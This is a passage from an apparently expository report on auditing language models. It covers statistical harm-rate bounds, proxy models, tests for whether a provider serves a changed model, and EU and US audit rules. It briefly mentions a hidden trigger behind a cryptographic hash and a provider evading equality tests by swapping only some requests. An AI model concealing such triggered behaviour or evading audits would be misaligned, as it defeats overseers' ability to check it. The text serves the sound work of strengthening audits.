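A bound that holds for public requests may be wrong for private ones. In Sheahan and Carroll's comparison, 95% of the estimates from WildChat, a public dataset, were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Such estimates can help separate common problems from rare ones, but a factor of 11 is a wide margin for an audit that has to decide whether a rate is acceptable.

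Repeated requests add less information than new ones. If the auditor sends 300 requests ten times each and the target nearly always repeats its answer, as the closed agents tested by Zhao and colleagues did, the sample provides little more information than sending each request once. The bound is then close to 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent queries would give.

The bound is looser if the grader misses harmful replies. If it misses a fifth of them, a sample of 3,000 replies with none flagged bounds the true rate at 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%. An auditor who checks 20 kinds of harm and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence should use 6/n for each instead of 3/n.

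### Which estimates each kind of access allows

In the table, a managed environment is one where the company runs the auditor's tests on its own machines and releases only the results.

| Access | Estimates it makes possible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Harm rates and upper bounds for sampled requests, which an open model can help to choose | Very rare harms take too many queries |
| Token probabilities | Importance-weighted estimates from another model's rollouts | The weights become too uneven for long replies |
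| Reasoning text | Rates of behaviour that is hard to recognise from the answer, such as concealing uncertainty | The written reasoning may leave things out |
| Managed environment | Replays of private conversations, and agent tasks with realistic tools | The auditor depends on the company's set-up |
| Weights | Estimates of rare harms from an altered copy of the target | Real users' requests may still be missing |

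*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Cohere provide token probabilities through their chat interfaces, Google does so for some models, and Anthropic does not. For importance weighting, the auditor also needs the target's probabilities for text that the proxy wrote, which a service does not provide if it reports probabilities only for its own replies.

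An auditor can estimate hidden token probabilities by having the target continue the same text many times and counting how often each token comes next. Radvand and colleagues use this approach to test which model wrote a text, and with 1,000 samples their test worked nearly as well as with exact probabilities in most settings. Importance weighting is more sensitive to errors in these estimates, because the weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 99% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Its estimated probability is then zero, and so is the weight of the whole reply. At 1,000 samples per token, a 500-token reply would take 500,000 queries, far more than an auditor needs for a good direct estimate.

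### Checking the proxy against the target

Before using a proxy, an auditor can run both models on some of the same requests and compare them on the quantity under audit. These requests should not have been used to choose or adjust the proxy. Suppose that, on 1,000 such requests, the proxy flatters the user in 12% of replies and the target in 15%. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6 points. The auditor can then use the proxy on similar requests, allowing for an error of that size. The comparison is needed even when the models generally agree, because they can still differ on the audited quantity, as in the earlier example of the copied toxicity classifier that missed a disparity between groups.

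When a harm is rare, checking the proxy against the target takes enough target replies to bound the target's rate without the proxy. If neither model gives a harmful reply to the 1,000 requests, the target's replies alone are enough to put its rate below 0.3%. To confirm a rate below 0.01%, the auditor would need 30,000 harmless replies from the target, which would also make the proxy unnecessary.

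### Testing whether two sources serve the same model

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of replies could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models that needs only text. The auditor collects replies to the same requests from both sources and measures the similarity of two replies by the number of positions where they have the same token. Then

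distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

For example, if two replies from the same source share 20 tokens on average and two from different sources share 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is good evidence that the sources differ.

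With ten replies to each of 25 requests, the test typically detected watermarking or quantisation about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test also detected light retraining more than half of the time, even when the model was retrained on computer code and the requests came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except within the Llama family, where the power was about 75% for some pairs.

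Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one provider. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar.

A closed model has no public weights to serve as a reference, but an auditor can use its earlier replies instead. The auditor can save a few hundred replies at the time of the audit and repeat the requests months later. If a test finds a difference between the two sets, the audit's results may no longer apply. Comparing replies from the auditor's account with those from an ordinary customer's would also help show whether the company gave the auditor the same model as everyone else.

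Finding no difference is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose the new version is identical except that it gives a harmful reply 0.1% more often. The chance that 250 replies include any of the extra harmful ones is only 22%. The coupling argument used for the total variation bound then implies that no test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect the change more than 27% of the time. A provider who sends only some requests to a cheaper model is also hard to catch, because the expected distance grows with the square of the share of replaced replies. Replacing a tenth of them produces only a hundredth of the full distance.

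The test by Gao and colleagues also did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. A detected difference may therefore come from the software rather than a different model, although changing the software can also alter behaviour.

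Other tests need more access or measure something narrower. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks a service's output among about 100 samples from a reference model, using the reference's token probabilities. If the service is running the reference model, every rank is equally likely. Auditors can use the test on a service that claims to run an open model, but not on a closed model, because they have no reference to run.

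For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two services choose each tool in a fixed set of situations. Two agents may use nearly identical wording even though one issues a refund in 90% of runs and the other in 80%, but enough runs will reveal the difference. Comparing tool choices is closer to what an audit of actions needs than counting matching tokens, though it covers only the situations in the set.

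### The dispute over access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful inputs more effectively, study the model's internals and train it further to see what it could do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

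Whether an auditor needs the weights depends on the claim. An auditor can estimate a harm rate for sampled requests from text alone, and the weights wouldn't make a clean sample of 3,000 any more convincing. But bounding a rate at one in a million would take 3 million clean queries, and the method of Angell and colleagues, which needs fewer, requires an altered copy of the target. The case for deeper access is also strong when the auditor wants to rule out a hidden behaviour that random requests would almost never trigger. Even the weights may not be enough to find it, as in ARC's example of a trigger hidden behind a cryptographic hash.

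Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. They can't recall stolen weights, and whoever holds a copy can remove its safety training. Sheahan and Carroll point out that developers usually cannot share users' private conversations with outsiders. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access creates security risks and discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices.

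Some of these ideas are now in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluators adequate access, which can include token scores, reasoning text, internal activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The rule's words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement about what an evaluator needs.

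For monitoring after release, the Code lists several ways companies can give evaluators access, including an online interface, work on company premises and company-supplied hardware. Evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. In return, companies agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

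### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also lets a company rely on evidence about one model when it assesses another. In the terms used here, the older "safe reference model" is the proxy and the new model is the target. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
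2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the conditions hold, it doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations of the new model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access after release.

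This supports a claim about harm less well than it may seem to, because a less capable model can have a higher harm rate. Suppose the reference model is the skilled but cautious one from the earlier example, which succeeds at 80% of the harmful tasks it attempts and has a harm rate of 4%. The new model scores lower on a capability benchmark and succeeds at only 60% of the harmful tasks it attempts. But it agrees to help with 40% of harmful tasks, so its harm rate is 24%, six times the reference model's. The third condition excludes this case only if the company knows that the new model is more willing to help, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have discovered this.

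The reference model may never have had an outside evaluation either. A model can qualify as a reference if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment. The company must still know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

Outside auditors can't use the rule to justify using an open model as a proxy for a closed one. The rule is for companies assessing models whose details they know, and its condition about known differences would mean little for an auditor who can't see inside the target. Signing the Code is also optional. The experts who led the drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They assumed that only about 5 to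 15 companies would fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

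Stan lists five commitments with deadlines, none of which covers what the auditors may see. They could receive anything from ordinary query access to the weights themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the December deadlines do leave these points open.

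Desai describes the auditors' task as assessing whether the companies' safeguards work. Such an assessment may not produce a harm rate. An auditor could confirm that a company tests its filter every month and follows up each failure, without estimating how many harmful replies get through. Two companies could both meet the commitment with audits that support very different claims.

### What a proxy-based report should disclose

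Desai wants assessment reports to state their scope, their limits and what they excluded, and wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start. An audit that uses a proxy model should also give readers enough detail to separate evidence about the target from evidence about the proxy:

- **Models:** the exact versions of both, the dates of the queries, and settings such as the system prompt and temperature.
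- **The proxy's role:** whether it replaced the target's replies, scored them or only helped to choose the requests.
- **Requests:** where they came from, how the auditor sampled them and how many were distinct.
- **Direct evidence:** the number of replies from the target, the number that were harmful, the resulting bound and the grader's error rate.
- **Comparison with the target:** how far apart the two models were on the audited quantity, on requests not used to choose or adjust the proxy.
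- **Changes to the target:** the result of any test for a changed model, and how large a change it could have detected.
- **Access:** what the company provided, what it refused and whether it could alter or delay the report.

In the opening example, the auditor can report that the target gave no harmful reply to 3,000 randomly chosen requests, which puts its harm rate on such requests below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 0.01% figure is the proxy's harm rate, so reporting it as the target's would be wrong.
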